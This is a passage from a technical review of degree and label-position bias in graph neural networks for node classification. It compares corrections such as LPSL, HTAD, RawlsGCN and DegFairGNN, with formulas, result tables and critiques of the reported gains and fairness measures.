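The labelled end would not be a test node, but two unlabelled nodes of equal degree can also have different scores. In a path of four nodes with one end labelled, the two middle nodes both have degree 2 but score 0.44 and 0.13.

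The score also depends on a node's own degree, however, because symmetric normalisation always introduces a factor of $\sqrt{d_i}$. In the three-node path, removing this factor reduces the middle node's score from 0.47 to 0.33. If random walks from two unlabelled nodes have the same probability of reaching each labelled node at each step, but one node has degree 16 and the other degree 1, the first scores four times as high. A correlation between the score and accuracy may therefore partly be a correlation between degree and accuracy.

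### How well the score tracks accuracy

Han and colleagues tested the score on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, labelling 5 nodes per class, 20 nodes per class or 60% of each class. They used a GCN, APPNP and label propagation, an older method that ignores features and spreads the known labels along the edges. APPNP predicts from each node's own features, then averages the predictions over a wide neighbourhood using personalised PageRank weights.

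For each setting, the researchers divided test nodes into up to seven groups by degree, shortest-path distance or proximity score. Accuracy generally rose with the proximity score across networks and models. It also often rose with degree and fell with distance, but less consistently. APPNP showed little degree bias, and shortest-path distance worked poorly on CiteSeer, where linked nodes are less likely to share a class.

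Some of this agreement follows from how the methods work. Label propagation gives each node a score for every class by adding up its closeness to labelled nodes of that class. The proximity score is the total of these class scores, so when it is low, label propagation has little evidence for any class. APPNP also uses nearly the same matrix $P$. The GCN is a more independent test, since it uses only nearby nodes.

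Han and colleagues based the comparison on bar charts. They also reported the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies, with larger groups weighted more heavily. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Network and method | Groups by proximity score | Groups by degree | Groups by shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Cora, APPNP | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Cora, label propagation | 13.8 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
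| CiteSeer, GCN | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| CiteSeer, APPNP | 4.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| CiteSeer, label propagation | 23.4 | 13.7 | 7.4 |

On Cora, accuracy varied most between proximity groups, but on CiteSeer the accuracy of both GNNs varied more between degree groups. The measure ignores the order of the groups, so a large value does not necessarily mean that accuracy rises steadily with degree. Even so, these figures do not support the claim that proximity is a better guide than degree to accuracy gaps on every network.

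The gaps were clearest with 5 or 20 labels per class and much less noticeable with 60% of nodes labelled. At that rate, every test node had a labelled node within two hops.

*Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Donnat and colleagues, 2026) derives a theoretical bound on the error of a GNN that predicts a number for each node, such as a website's traffic. The bound depends on the share of nodes with labels and on how far information travels in the graph. It assumes that every node is equally likely to have a label and averages the error over all nodes, so it cannot show which nodes' predictions worsen most when labels are scarce.

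### A correction that equalises the score

Han and colleagues' correction, called LPSL, replaces the graph filter with a new matrix $B$ in which every node has the same proximity score, $c$:

$$\min_B\ \lVert I - B \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\big(B^\top \tilde{L} B\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad B\,T\,\mathbf{1} = c\,\mathbf{1}$$

The first term encourages each node to keep its own information. The second, in which $\tilde{L} = I - \tilde{A}$, encourages linked nodes to have similar weights, and λ balances the two terms. A further penalty makes most entries of $B$ zero, which saves memory on large graphs. Training then proceeds as usual with $B$ in place of the original filter.

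Without the constraint, the solution is $M = \alpha P$ with α = 1/(1 + λ), which is ordinary personalised PageRank. Solving the problem with the constraint, but without the penalty, gives the following weight for node i on a labelled node j:

$$B_{ij} = M_{ij} + \frac{c - s_i}{n_L}$$

where $s_i$ is the total weight that node i gave to labelled nodes under $M$, and $n_L$ is the number of labelled nodes. Any shortfall is divided equally among all the labelled nodes. With 20 labels for each of seven classes, a poorly placed node gives the same extra weight to all 140, whatever their class. Every node ends up with the same total weight on labelled nodes, but the extra weight does not indicate which class a poorly placed node belongs to.

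The table shows the accuracy of a GCN before and after the correction, as percentages.

| Labels per class | Cora, before | Cora, after | CiteSeer, before | CiteSeer, after | PubMed, before | PubMed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.7 | 76.6 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 72.8 | 75.7 |
| 20 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 60% of nodes | 88.6 | 88.8 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 87.8 |

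The correction helped most when labels were scarce, as the label-position explanation predicts. But it also let the GCN draw on a much wider neighbourhood, which could produce the same pattern. APPNP already has that reach without equalising anything, and adding the correction raised its accuracy on Cora with 5 labels per class only from 75.9% to 77.2%. Most of the GCN's gain may therefore come from wider reach. Han and colleagues varied λ and $c$ but did not test the GCN with the constraint removed, which would have separated the two effects.

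On arXiv, where 54% of nodes had labels, the correction left the GCN's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered APPNP's from 71.6% to 69.2%.

The correction also reduced the differences between groups. For the GCN on Cora, the standard deviation fell from 6.2 to 4.4 points between proximity groups and from 5.7 to 4.7 between degree groups. GRADE, a method designed to reduce degree bias, also lowered the standard deviation between degree groups to 4.7. But on CiteSeer, the standard deviation between proximity groups was higher with GRADE (4.7 points) than with the GCN (3.8). A correction aimed at degree can therefore leave some nodes at a disadvantage because of where the labels are.

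### Graphs with several types of node

Many real networks contain more than one type of node. A bibliographic network, for example, may link authors to papers and papers to venues. In *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang (2025) adapted the proximity score to such graphs under the name "heterogeneous label impact degree". The calculation is nearly the same, but edges are weighted by the types of node they join. Edges between nodes of the same type count for more, and so do edges of a rare kind.

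Zhang measured how well the score tracks accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between node i's rank by the score and its rank by accuracy, and $N$ is the number of nodes. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Zhang used networks of films (IMDB), authors (DBLP) and papers (ACM), with HAN, a model designed for graphs of this kind. The score generally correlated strongly with accuracy on IMDB and DBLP, while degree did not capture the differences well. The gaps again narrowed as the share of labelled nodes rose.

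On ACM, where papers also link directly to papers, the score worked poorly until Zhang gave those links extra weight. Because its weights can be adjusted, the score can be fitted to the data more freely than degree can. Zhang also plotted average accuracy for seven groups of nodes. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual nodes, so a clear rise across the groups does not mean that the score predicts accuracy well for any one node.

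Zhang's correction, HTAD, creates a second version of the graph by adding and removing edges at random. The probability that an edge between nodes u and v appears in it is

$$p_{uv} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-p_0)\,e^{-\lambda|\delta_{uv}|} & \text{if the edge is in the original graph} \\ 1 - e^{-\lambda|\delta_{uv}|} & \text{if it is a permitted new edge} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta_{uv}$ is the difference between the two nodes' scores, and λ here controls how many edges the new graph has. Zhang set $p_0$ to 0.5. If two nodes have equal scores, an existing edge between them has a 50% chance of staying and a new edge never appears. The larger the difference, the likelier an edge becomes, so poorly placed nodes gain links to well-placed ones. The model then uses contrastive learning, which trains it to match each node's representations in the two versions, together with the usual training on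 labels.

With 5% of the original training labels, HTAD raised HAN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 80.6% to 83.1% on ACM, from 44.9% to 47.1% on IMDB and from 61.7% to 62.6% on DBLP. With 50% of the labels, the gains were at most 0.4 points. At the 5% rate, the standard deviation of accuracy across the seven groups fell from about 21 to 15 points on ACM, from 30 to 26 on IMDB and from 29 to 27 on DBLP.

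Part of HTAD's benefit on ACM may not come from using label position. GRACE, a contrastive method that drops edges at random without using the score, achieved about 70% of HTAD's reduction in variance between groups on ACM. It barely reduced the variance on DBLP and slightly increased it on IMDB, so the case for using label position is stronger on those two networks.

### Whether label position replaces degree

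When nodes are labelled at random, those with more edges are more likely to have a labelled neighbour. At Cora's labelling rate, the chance is about 5% for a node with one edge and 41% for a node with ten. Tang and colleagues argue that nodes with labelled neighbours contribute to training more often, because the model uses their features to predict those neighbours' labels. Degree therefore affects accuracy partly by changing how likely a node is to have a labelled neighbour.

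If degree mattered only through a node's proximity to labelled nodes, giving every node the same proximity score should remove the differences between degree groups. In Han and colleagues' experiments on Cora and CiteSeer, it reduced the standard deviation between those groups by only 11% to 29%. The test is imperfect because the correction equalises the total weight on labelled nodes but not how informative those nodes are.

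Low-degree nodes still tended to have higher loss in Subramonian and colleagues' experiment on the Physics network, where many nodes were labelled. Ma and colleagues found something similar on arXiv, where about 60% of nodes were in the training set. Accuracy fell as degree fell, but shortest-path distance made no difference for most test nodes. On a large network of products with a smaller share of labels, accuracy did not fall as degree fell.

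These results fit the theory that extra neighbours also help by averaging out unusual features, even when none of them has a label. Label position therefore does not replace degree as an explanation, but it does account for differences that degree cannot, such as those between nodes of equal degree at different distances from a label. None of these studies compares nodes matched on both degree and distance from a label, so how much each contributes remains uncertain.

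### Choosing which nodes to label

Spreading out the labelled nodes can reduce the disadvantage of distant nodes. *Partition-Based Active Learning for Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for doing this, called GraphPart. It divides the graph into communities, then chooses which nodes to label within each one to minimise the total distance, measured by aggregated features, from every node to its nearest labelled node. GraphPart was more accurate than earlier selection methods on several benchmarks, and it reduced the accuracy gaps found in the 2021 experiments. However, minimising the total distance can leave a few nodes far from any label.

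*Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which requires every node to be within a set distance of a labelled one. This protects the most remote nodes, but the number of labels it needs can vary greatly, which is a problem when the budget is fixed.

John, Meierhans and Probst Gutenberg (2026), in *An Approximation Algorithm for Graph Label Selection*, address the problem with a fixed budget. They look for a set of labelled nodes $L$ that maximises

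$$\Psi(L) = \min_{S}\ \frac{\mathrm{cut}(S)}{|S|}$$

where $S$ is any group of unlabelled nodes, $|S|$ is the number of nodes in it and $\mathrm{cut}(S)$ is the total weight of the edges that connect it to the rest of the graph. A low value means that some group of unlabelled nodes has few connections to the outside for its size. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. John and colleagues' algorithm keeps to the budget and guarantees a value within a factor of roughly $\log^{1.5} n$ of the best possible, where $n$ is the number of nodes.

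This measure does not always favour labelling hubs. Suppose a hub has six neighbours with no other links. With one label to place, it is best to label the hub, which gives a value of 1, compared with 1/6 for any other node. With six labels, it is best to leave the hub unlabelled, which gives a value of 6, compared with 1 for leaving out any other node. In an unweighted graph, the value cannot exceed the lowest degree among the unlabelled nodes, so the measure can favour labelling poorly connected nodes.

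Ma and colleagues' experiment with labelled hubs also shows that giving each class the same number of labels does not balance the classes if one class has its labels on hubs and the others have theirs at the edge of the network.

Many selection methods instead choose the nodes the model is least sure about. In *GATTA*, Bánfi, Gézsi and Formanek (2026) improve this approach by averaging the model's uncertainty over several slightly altered copies of the graph. They start with one randomly chosen labelled node per class, then label one more node at a time, retraining the model after each. They note that neighbourhood aggregation makes it harder to distinguish uncertainty that more labels would reduce from noise that would remain, which can bias the choice of nodes. Picking uncertain nodes may select remote ones, but unlike a coverage rule, it does not guarantee that every part of the network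 has a labelled node nearby.

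## Trials of corrections that change how a model combines neighbours

A developer who cannot label more nodes can change how the model combines the information it already has. Between 2020 and 2023, four research teams tested such corrections, most of which narrowed the gaps between well-connected and poorly connected nodes on most networks. DegFairGNN, the correction tested in the most detail, reduced the parity gap on a network of conference papers from 44.6 to 12.4 percentage points, with slightly higher accuracy than an ordinary GCN. But the parity gap is a doubtful measure on that network, because a node's class is probably related to its degree. A 2025 retest on other networks also gave weaker results.

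### Separate parameters for each degree

An ordinary GNN applies the same learned weights to every node. Tang and colleagues argue that this puts low-degree nodes at a disadvantage, because high-degree nodes dominate training. Their model, SL-DSGCN, therefore adds a second weight matrix for each degree:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} P_{ij}\,\big(W^{(l)} + W^{(l)}_{d_j}\big)\, h_j^{(l)}\right)$$

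All nodes share $W^{(l)}$, while $W^{(l)}_{d_j}$ depends on the degree of neighbour j. Some degrees have too few nodes for a model to learn a matrix from them alone, so a recurrent neural network generates the matrices one at a time, each from the matrix for the degree below it. Nodes with similar degrees therefore get related weights. All nodes with more than ten edges share one degree-specific matrix.

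The other half of the method creates extra labels. Label propagation guesses the classes of unlabelled nodes, and a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates its own uncertainty, makes a second set of guesses. The model then trains on the true labels and on the guesses where the two agree. The training step for node i is

$$\eta_i = \eta \, e^{-\alpha c_i}\, e^{\beta d_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the uncertainty. Uncertain guesses count for less, but high-degree nodes count for more, which is odd in a method meant to help low-degree nodes. With the reported setting of β = 1, the formula gives a node with ten edges a step about 8,100 times as large as a node with one edge, so the authors presumably rescaled the degrees first.

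The table lists the two halves separately and gives accuracy in percent with 0.5% and 4% of nodes labelled (about 14 and 108 nodes in Cora).

| Model | Cora, 0.5% | Cora, 4% | CiteSeer, 0.5% | CiteSeer, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 35.9 | 75.7 | 34.5 | 58.7 |
| Degree-specific weights only | 36.1 | 77.0 | 37.5 | 60.2 |
| Extra labels only | 52.1 | 80.2 | 52.8 | 64.0 |
| Both (SL-DSGCN) | 53.6 | 81.1 | 54.1 | 64.5 |

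Most of the gain comes from the extra labels. Adding the degree-specific weights to the extra labels raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.7 points across five labelling rates on each network. This fits the evidence that a shortage of nearby labels causes much of the problem when labels are scarce. Tang and colleagues also found that the full model improved most on nodes with five or fewer edges.

Later tests of the degree-specific weights without the extra labels gave mixed results. Kang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 30.3% on Cora-ML, against 80.1% for a GCN. They found no public code and wrote their own version, which may explain the low accuracy, since Tang and colleagues had reached 77.0% on Cora with a similar share of labels. Liu and colleagues also wrote their own version, which was more accurate than a GCN on Chameleon and had smaller parity and equal opportunity gaps there. On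 Squirrel and EMNLP, both gaps were larger than the GCN's.

### How degree enters the training gradient

RawlsGCN, by Kang and colleagues, gives every node the same weights but changes how much each node counts in training. It does this through the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change. For one layer of a GCN, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W} = (PH)^\top G = \sum_i \rho_i\; \bar{h}_i^\top g_i, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j P_{ij}$$

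Here $P$ is the graph filter and $H$ contains the representations that enter the layer. Row i of $G$, written $g_i$, shows how the loss depends on node i's values before the non-linear function, and $\bar{h}_i$ is the weighted average of the representations in i's neighbourhood. Node i therefore contributes to the gradient in proportion to $\rho_i$, the sum of row i of $P$.

Symmetric normalisation leaves these sums unequal. If every neighbour has three edges and, as in a GCN, each node also has an edge to itself, the sum is 0.85 for a node with one neighbour and 1.94 for a node with fifteen. The better-connected node counts 2.3 times as much, other things being equal.

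Kang and colleagues also group the same gradient by the node that supplies the features, so that each node's weight is its column sum in the filter. Plain averaging makes every row sum to one, but a hub can still have a large column sum because many nodes include it in their averages. Kang and colleagues therefore use a doubly stochastic filter, in which every row and every column sums to one.

The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds this filter by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until their sums converge to one. Kang and colleagues prove that it always converges for a GCN's filter, because each node's edge to itself keeps the diagonal positive. Each round takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

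In a path of three nodes, for example, the GCN's filter has row sums of 0.91 for the two ends and 1.15 for the middle node. After rescaling, each end gives a weight of 0.62 to itself and 0.38 to the middle node, while the middle node gives 0.24 to itself and 0.38 to each end. The ends now count as much as the middle in the formula, but they have no new information. They rely slightly more on their own features, whose share of the total weight rises from 55% to 62%.

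The method has two versions. RawlsGCN-Graph uses the new filter for both training and predictions. RawlsGCN-Grad keeps the original filter for predictions and uses the new one only to calculate the gradient, so its training steps do not follow the exact gradient of the loss.

In their 2025 survey, Xia and colleagues credit this work with identifying the root cause of the unfairness, but the theorem does not establish that. Making $\rho_i$ equal does not give nodes equal influence, because $g_i$ also varies. In the last layer, $g_i$ is zero for every unlabelled node, and in earlier layers it depends on a node's routes to labelled ones. The theorem also covers only training. The bound by Subramonian and colleagues implies that a low-degree node can still have too little information around it when the model makes its prediction.

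### Results for RawlsGCN

Kang and colleagues trained two-layer models on six homophilic networks with 20 labels per class, and added Chameleon as a heterophilic test. They scored bias as the variance in average loss across node degrees, which Luo and colleagues list as the measure of degree bias in their 2025 survey. Accuracy is in percent.

| Network | GCN, accuracy | GCN, bias | RawlsGCN-Graph, accuracy | RawlsGCN-Graph, bias | RawlsGCN-Grad, accuracy | RawlsGCN-Grad, bias |
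|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 80.1 | 0.392 | 77.0 | 0.105 | 79.3 | 0.232 |
| CiteSeer | 68.6 | 0.353 | 69.3 | 0.196 | 68.8 | 0.283 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.3 | 0.075 | 92.5 | 0.043 | 92.7 | 0.058 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 94.0 | 0.023 | 94.1 | 0.016 | 94.2 | 0.021 |
| Amazon-Computers | 64.8 | 0.353 | 80.2 | 0.121 | 74.2 | 0.195 |
| Amazon-Photo | 79.6 | 0.646 | 88.6 | 0.071 | 83.7 | 0.186 |
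| Chameleon | 60.1 | 0.504 | 50.6 | 0.098 | 45.9 | 0.138 |

Both versions reduced the bias score on every network. On Amazon-Photo, predictions also improved for nodes of all degrees. A straight line fitted to the GCN's accuracy rises from about 74% at degree 1 to 91% at degree 50, while the line for RawlsGCN-Graph rises from 82% to 94%. Low-degree nodes gained more than high-degree nodes, which narrowed the gap between them.

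The large gains on the two Amazon networks may be partly due to how the researchers trained the GCN. They tried seven learning rates for RawlsGCN but used the published settings for the GCN. REDRESS, a method that aims to treat similar individuals alike, uses the same GCN design and reached 80.4% on Amazon-Computers and 89.0% on Amazon-Photo, so a GCN can reach about this accuracy without the new filter.

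Kang and colleagues also replaced the doubly stochastic filter with simpler ones. For RawlsGCN-Graph, applying symmetric normalisation a second time gave bias scores within 0.005 of the full method's on all six homophilic networks. Dividing each row by its sum gave a lower bias score than the full method on three of the six. So the benefit of RawlsGCN-Graph does not depend on making both rows and columns sum exactly to one. The choice of filter mattered more for RawlsGCN-Grad on the Amazon networks. On Amazon-Photo, its bias score was 0.186 with the doubly stochastic filter and 0.744 with the second symmetric normalisation.

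On Chameleon, RawlsGCN-Graph lost 9.5 points of accuracy and RawlsGCN-Grad lost 14.2, so part of the reduction in bias could be levelling down. Kang and colleagues still describe their methods as having the best balance of accuracy and bias, but DEMO-Net improved on the GCN on both, with an accuracy of 63.8% and a bias score of 0.352. REDRESS had the lowest bias score, 0.020, but its accuracy was 23.8%, close to the 20% that guessing would achieve with five equally common classes.

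RawlsGCN's clearest advantage is its efficiency. It has no more parameters than a GCN. RawlsGCN-Graph took 12 seconds to train on Amazon-Photo, while the degree-specific model took 45 minutes and DEMO-Net took two and a half hours.

### How DegFairGNN changes the aggregation step

DegFairGNN, by Liu and colleagues, adds a learned vector to what each node receives from its neighbours. The model first splits the nodes at a threshold $K$, which is the average degree by default. Nodes with at most $K$ edges form the low-degree group $S_0$, and the rest form the high-degree group $S_1$. Since a few nodes with very many edges raise the average, $S_0$ usually contains most of the nodes.

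In each layer, the model then averages the representations of all nodes within r hops of node v, including v itself. This average is the context embedding:

$$c_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{mean}\big\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \text{ is within } r \text{ hops of } v\big\}$$

A small neural network turns the context embedding into a correction. The two groups have separate networks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, so the model can correct them in different ways. A second adjustment depends on the node's own degree:

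$$D_g(v) = (\gamma_v + \mathbf{1}) \odot f_g\big(c_v^{(l)}\big) + \beta_v$$

where g is 0 or 1, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\gamma_v$ scales the correction and $\beta_v$ shifts it. Two further networks compute them from an encoding of the node's degree, which consists of sines and cosines:

$$\delta(v)_{2i} = \sin\left(\frac{d_v}{10000^{2i/m}}\right), \qquad \delta(v)_{2i+1} = \cos\left(\frac{d_v}{10000^{2i/m}}\right)$$

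where $m$ is the length of the encoding. Nodes with similar degrees have similar encodings, so their scaling and shifting are similar too. This softens the break at the threshold, where two nodes whose degrees differ by one fall into different groups.

The new aggregation step adds the correction for the node's own group:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{Aggr}\big(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big) + \varepsilon\, D_{g(v)}(v)\Big)$$

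Aggr is the base model's usual way of combining neighbours, such as a GCN's weighted sum, and ε sets the strength of the correction. Liu and colleagues say that the correction "complements" the neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes and "distils" those of high-degree nodes, removing an excess. But the formula is the same for both groups, so any such difference must come from training.

Training minimises four losses together:

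$$L = L_1 + \mu L_2 + \lambda (L_3 + L_4)$$

$L_1$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. $L_2$ is the fairness loss, which compares the average predicted probabilities $\hat{p}_v$ of the two groups in the training data:

$$L_2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{|S_0|}\sum_{v \in S_0} \hat{p}_v - \frac{1}{|S_1|}\sum_{v \in S_1} \hat{p}_v \right\rVert^2$$

The perfect classifier in the earlier example puts 30% of low-degree nodes and 50% of high-degree nodes in class A. If it is certain of every prediction, its fairness loss is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, so training pushes it away from the correct answers. A model that predicts the same class for every node has a fairness loss of zero.

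$L_3$ keeps the two corrections distinct. It penalises $D_1$ for producing large values when applied to low-degree nodes, and $D_0$ for doing so on high-degree nodes:

$$L_3 = \sum_l \left( \sum_{v \in S_0} \lVert D_1(v) \rVert^2 + \sum_{v \in S_1} \lVert D_0(v) \rVert^2 \right)$$

$L_4$ adds up the squared sizes of $\gamma_v$ and $\beta_v$ over all training nodes and layers, which discourages extreme scaling and shifting.

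### The trial on three networks

Liu and colleagues tested DegFairGCN, a version with a GCN as its base, on Chameleon, Squirrel and EMNLP. Over five runs, they trained on 60% of the nodes, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%.

The nine baselines are an ordinary GCN, three methods designed to improve predictions for low-degree nodes, and five fairness methods for sensitive attributes, with degree as the attribute. The three low-degree methods are Tang and colleagues' degree-specific model; Residual2Vec, which corrects random walks for degree; and Tail-GNN, which estimates what is missing from small neighbourhoods.

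Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap, then the equal opportunity gap. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points, for the top and bottom 20% of nodes at r = 1.

| Method | Chameleon | Squirrel | EMNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 62.5 / 9.7 / 36.1 | 47.9 / 13.4 / 27.0 | 78.9 / 44.6 / 34.1 |
| Degree-specific weights | 63.9 / 8.8 / 25.1 | 40.7 / 16.1 / 32.6 | 82.2 / 50.0 / 46.9 |
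| Residual2Vec | 49.0 / 14.5 / 37.3 | 28.5 / 25.1 / 34.5 | 80.7 / 12.9 / 11.3 |
| Tail-GNN | 66.1 / 8.5 / 26.1 | 42.6 / 18.9 / 33.6 | 83.7 / 41.2 / 36.8 |
| FairWalk | 56.4 / 8.2 / 22.9 | 37.7 / 7.9 / 17.1 | 82.2 / 33.5 / 30.7 |
| CFC | 63.0 / 10.1 / 29.5 | 45.6 / 12.4 / 21.6 | 80.2 / 56.6 / 45.2 |
| FairGNN | 70.7 / 7.3 / 26.8 | 57.3 / 13.0 / 17.6 | 86.8 / 58.2 / 51.6 |
| FairAdj | 51.7 / 9.8 / 27.5 | 35.2 / 16.6 / 27.5 | 76.5 / 40.4 / 41.9 |
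| FairVGNN | 72.3 / 8.9 / 26.0 | 47.0 / 26.7 / 35.8 | 84.0 / 43.9 / 41.0 |
| DegFairGCN | 69.9 / 5.9 / 21.6 | 59.2 / 9.5 / 16.4 | 79.9 / 12.4 / 8.5 |

DegFairGCN had smaller gaps than its base model on all three networks and was also more accurate. On EMNLP, accuracy rose from 78.92% to 79.92% while the parity gap fell from 44.55 to 12.38 points. FairGNN was much more accurate there, at 86.81%, or about 36 more correct predictions than DegFairGCN among the 520 test papers. But its parity gap was 58.23 points.

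The comparison at r = 2 groups nodes by the number of two-step walks that start at them and includes only three of the baselines. Each cell gives the parity gap, then the equal opportunity gap.

| Network | GCN | FairWalk | FairGNN | DegFairGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 6.0 / 26.9 | 10.4 / 25.5 | 6.7 / 23.7 | 5.3 / 19.1 |
| Squirrel | 14.6 / 28.6 | 9.6 / 17.4 | 11.1 / 16.3 | 8.3 / 15.0 |
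| EMNLP | 45.0 / 34.7 | 34.8 / 31.1 | 52.9 / 45.8 | 10.9 / 8.7 |

DegFairGCN had the smallest gap in every case. Its lead in parity on Chameleon means little, because chance alone can produce gaps of about 5 points there.

### Where it did not win

FairWalk had a smaller parity gap than DegFairGCN on Squirrel at r = 1, though its accuracy was 21.5 points lower. With groups of 30%, FairWalk also had a smaller equal opportunity gap on Squirrel, at 15.0 points compared with 17.7 for DegFairGCN.

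On EMNLP, Residual2Vec almost matched DegFairGCN. Its accuracy was 0.8 points higher, and its equal opportunity gap was 2.7 points larger. Its parity gap was 0.5 points larger, which is well within the variation between runs. Residual2Vec did badly on the two Wikipedia networks, so the similar results may be specific to EMNLP.

The correction also widened the equal opportunity gap when Liu and colleagues used a graph attention network as the base on EMNLP. The gap rose from 8.4 to 12.3 points at r = 1 and, according to their appendix, from 7.9 to 11.4 at r = 2. The standard deviation between runs was about 6 points, so the increase may be due to chance. The corrected model was still better in most respects, with accuracy rising from 70.4% to 81.6% and the parity gap falling from 24.4 to 14.1 points.

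With GraphSAGE as the base model, the correction halved both gaps on EMNLP and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the remaining parity gap of 28.4 points was more than twice DegFairGCN's, so how well the correction works depends partly on the base model.

### Which parts of the model matter

Liu and colleagues removed parts of DegFairGCN one at a time. Without scaling and shifting, accuracy and fairness often got worse. When both groups shared the same correction network, the gaps generally widened. Removing the correction left a GCN with only the extra fairness loss, and the gaps were larger in most cases. They conclude that a fairness loss is not enough without a change to the aggregation step.

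That conclusion is least secure for EMNLP, where the improvement was greatest. According to the appendix, the correction's strength, ε, was 1 on the Wikipedia networks but only 0.001 on EMNLP. The fairness loss had its largest weight on EMNLP, with μ = 0.01, compared with 0.001 on Chameleon and 0.0001 on Squirrel. The correction network could partly compensate for the small ε by producing larger values, but these settings suggest that much of the improvement on EMNLP came from the fairness loss.

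This approach can fail if the fairness loss has too much weight. When Liu and colleagues increased that weight, μ, to between 0.1 and 1 on EMNLP, both gaps approached zero because the model gradually came to predict the same class for every paper.

The choice of threshold, $K$, had less effect. Accuracy stayed stable as $K$ varied from a quarter of the average degree to four times the average, and the gaps were generally smallest when $K$ equalled the average. The correction roughly doubles the computation needed for aggregation, but the model could still handle a network of a million products, while FairGNN ran out of memory at 80,000.

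### Generalized degree in name and in training

Liu and colleagues present their method as a correction for generalized degree, but both the split at the threshold and the degree encoding use only the ordinary, one-hop degree. In the earlier example, nodes u and w have one neighbour each, but only u's neighbour is a hub. Both nodes belong to the low-degree group and get the same scaling and shifting, so only the context embedding can distinguish them.

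Liu and colleagues justify the one-hop split by noting that each layer of a GNN gathers information from one hop away. The context embedding could reach further, but their complexity analysis sets its range to one hop as well. The embedding is then an average of the node and its direct neighbours, which a GCN already combines, so the correction can change how the model uses this information but does not add any.

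The smaller gaps at r = 2 are therefore not evidence that the model corrects for multi-hop structure. They more likely arise because nodes with many neighbours also tend to have many two-step walks, so the groups at r = 1 and r = 2 overlap.

### Labels that may follow degree

The classes in all three networks measure popularity. Chameleon and Squirrel use page traffic, and EMNLP uses citations from outside the conference. In EMNLP, two papers share an edge if at least two EMNLP papers cite both, so any paper with an edge has at least two citations from within the conference. Such papers are very likely cited more often elsewhere too.

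FairGNN's results give a rough idea of how strongly class is associated with degree on EMNLP. FairGNN misclassifies 13.2% of papers overall. If its error rate is no higher than that in either degree group, the share of papers it predicts to be highly cited is within 13.2 points of the true share in each group. Its parity gap of 58.2 points would then imply that the true shares differ by at least about 32 points. A perfect classifier would have a parity gap equal to that true difference, so DegFairGCN could have a gap of only 12.4 points only by misclassifying some papers.

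Liu and colleagues chose these networks because they want predictions that do not vary with a node's degree. But FairGNN would be better for someone who wants to know which papers other researchers cite.

The equal opportunity gap is stronger evidence for DegFairGCN, because it compares papers of the same true class. DegFairGCN's gap was 8.5 points, compared with 34.1 for the GCN and 51.6 for FairGNN, and its overall accuracy was no lower than the GCN's. FairGNN's large gap suggests that it relied heavily on degree and often misclassified papers that did not fit the pattern, such as highly cited papers with few links.

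Liu and colleagues report accuracy only for all nodes together, so their results do not show which group gained. Overall accuracy was 7.5 points higher on Chameleon and 11.4 points higher on Squirrel, so the correction is unlikely to have only lowered accuracy for the better-served group. But both datasets contain duplicated nodes, so a model can score higher by memorising.

### Degree as a sensitive attribute

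A simpler approach would be to take an existing method for gender or race and put degree in its place. FairGNN, by Dai and Wang, is a good example. It trains a second model, the adversary, to guess the sensitive attribute from a node's representation, while the GNN learns representations that defeat the adversary:

$$\min_{\text{GNN}}\ \max_{a}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{v \in S_1}\big[\log a(h_v)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{v \in S_0}\big[\log\big(1 - a(h_v)\big)\big]$$

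With degree as the attribute, $a(h_v)$ is the adversary's estimate of the probability that node v is in the high-degree group. Dai and Wang also use a separate GCN to estimate the attribute for people who have not disclosed it. This step is unnecessary for degree, because every node's degree is known from the graph.

Of the other methods, CFC also uses an adversary, but to filter the attribute out of finished representations. FairWalk changes the random walks, FairAdj changes the edge weights, and FairVGNN masks features that reveal the attribute.

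At r = 1, DegFairGCN had a smaller gap than these five methods in 29 of 30 comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that treating degree as a sensitive attribute cannot fundamentally solve the problem, and that an ordinary GCN is generally about as fair as these methods. Their results support the second claim on EMNLP, where only FairWalk reduced both gaps and FairGNN and CFC increased them. But on Chameleon, all five methods had a smaller equal opportunity gap than the GCN. FairGNN also reduced both gaps on both Wikipedia networks while raising accuracy by 8 to 9 points. On Squirrel, its equal opportunity gap was 1.2 points larger than DegFairGCN's, less than the variation between runs.

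The comparison also favours DegFairGCN because its fairness loss is close to the parity gap that the researchers then measure, while FairWalk, for example, has no such loss. The fairest test of the simpler approach is DegFairGCN without the correction, since this is an ordinary GCN that treats the degree group as a sensitive attribute and penalises differences in predictions. Its gaps were larger than the full model's in most cases, which supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but the difference was smaller than the comparison with FairGNN on EMNLP suggests.

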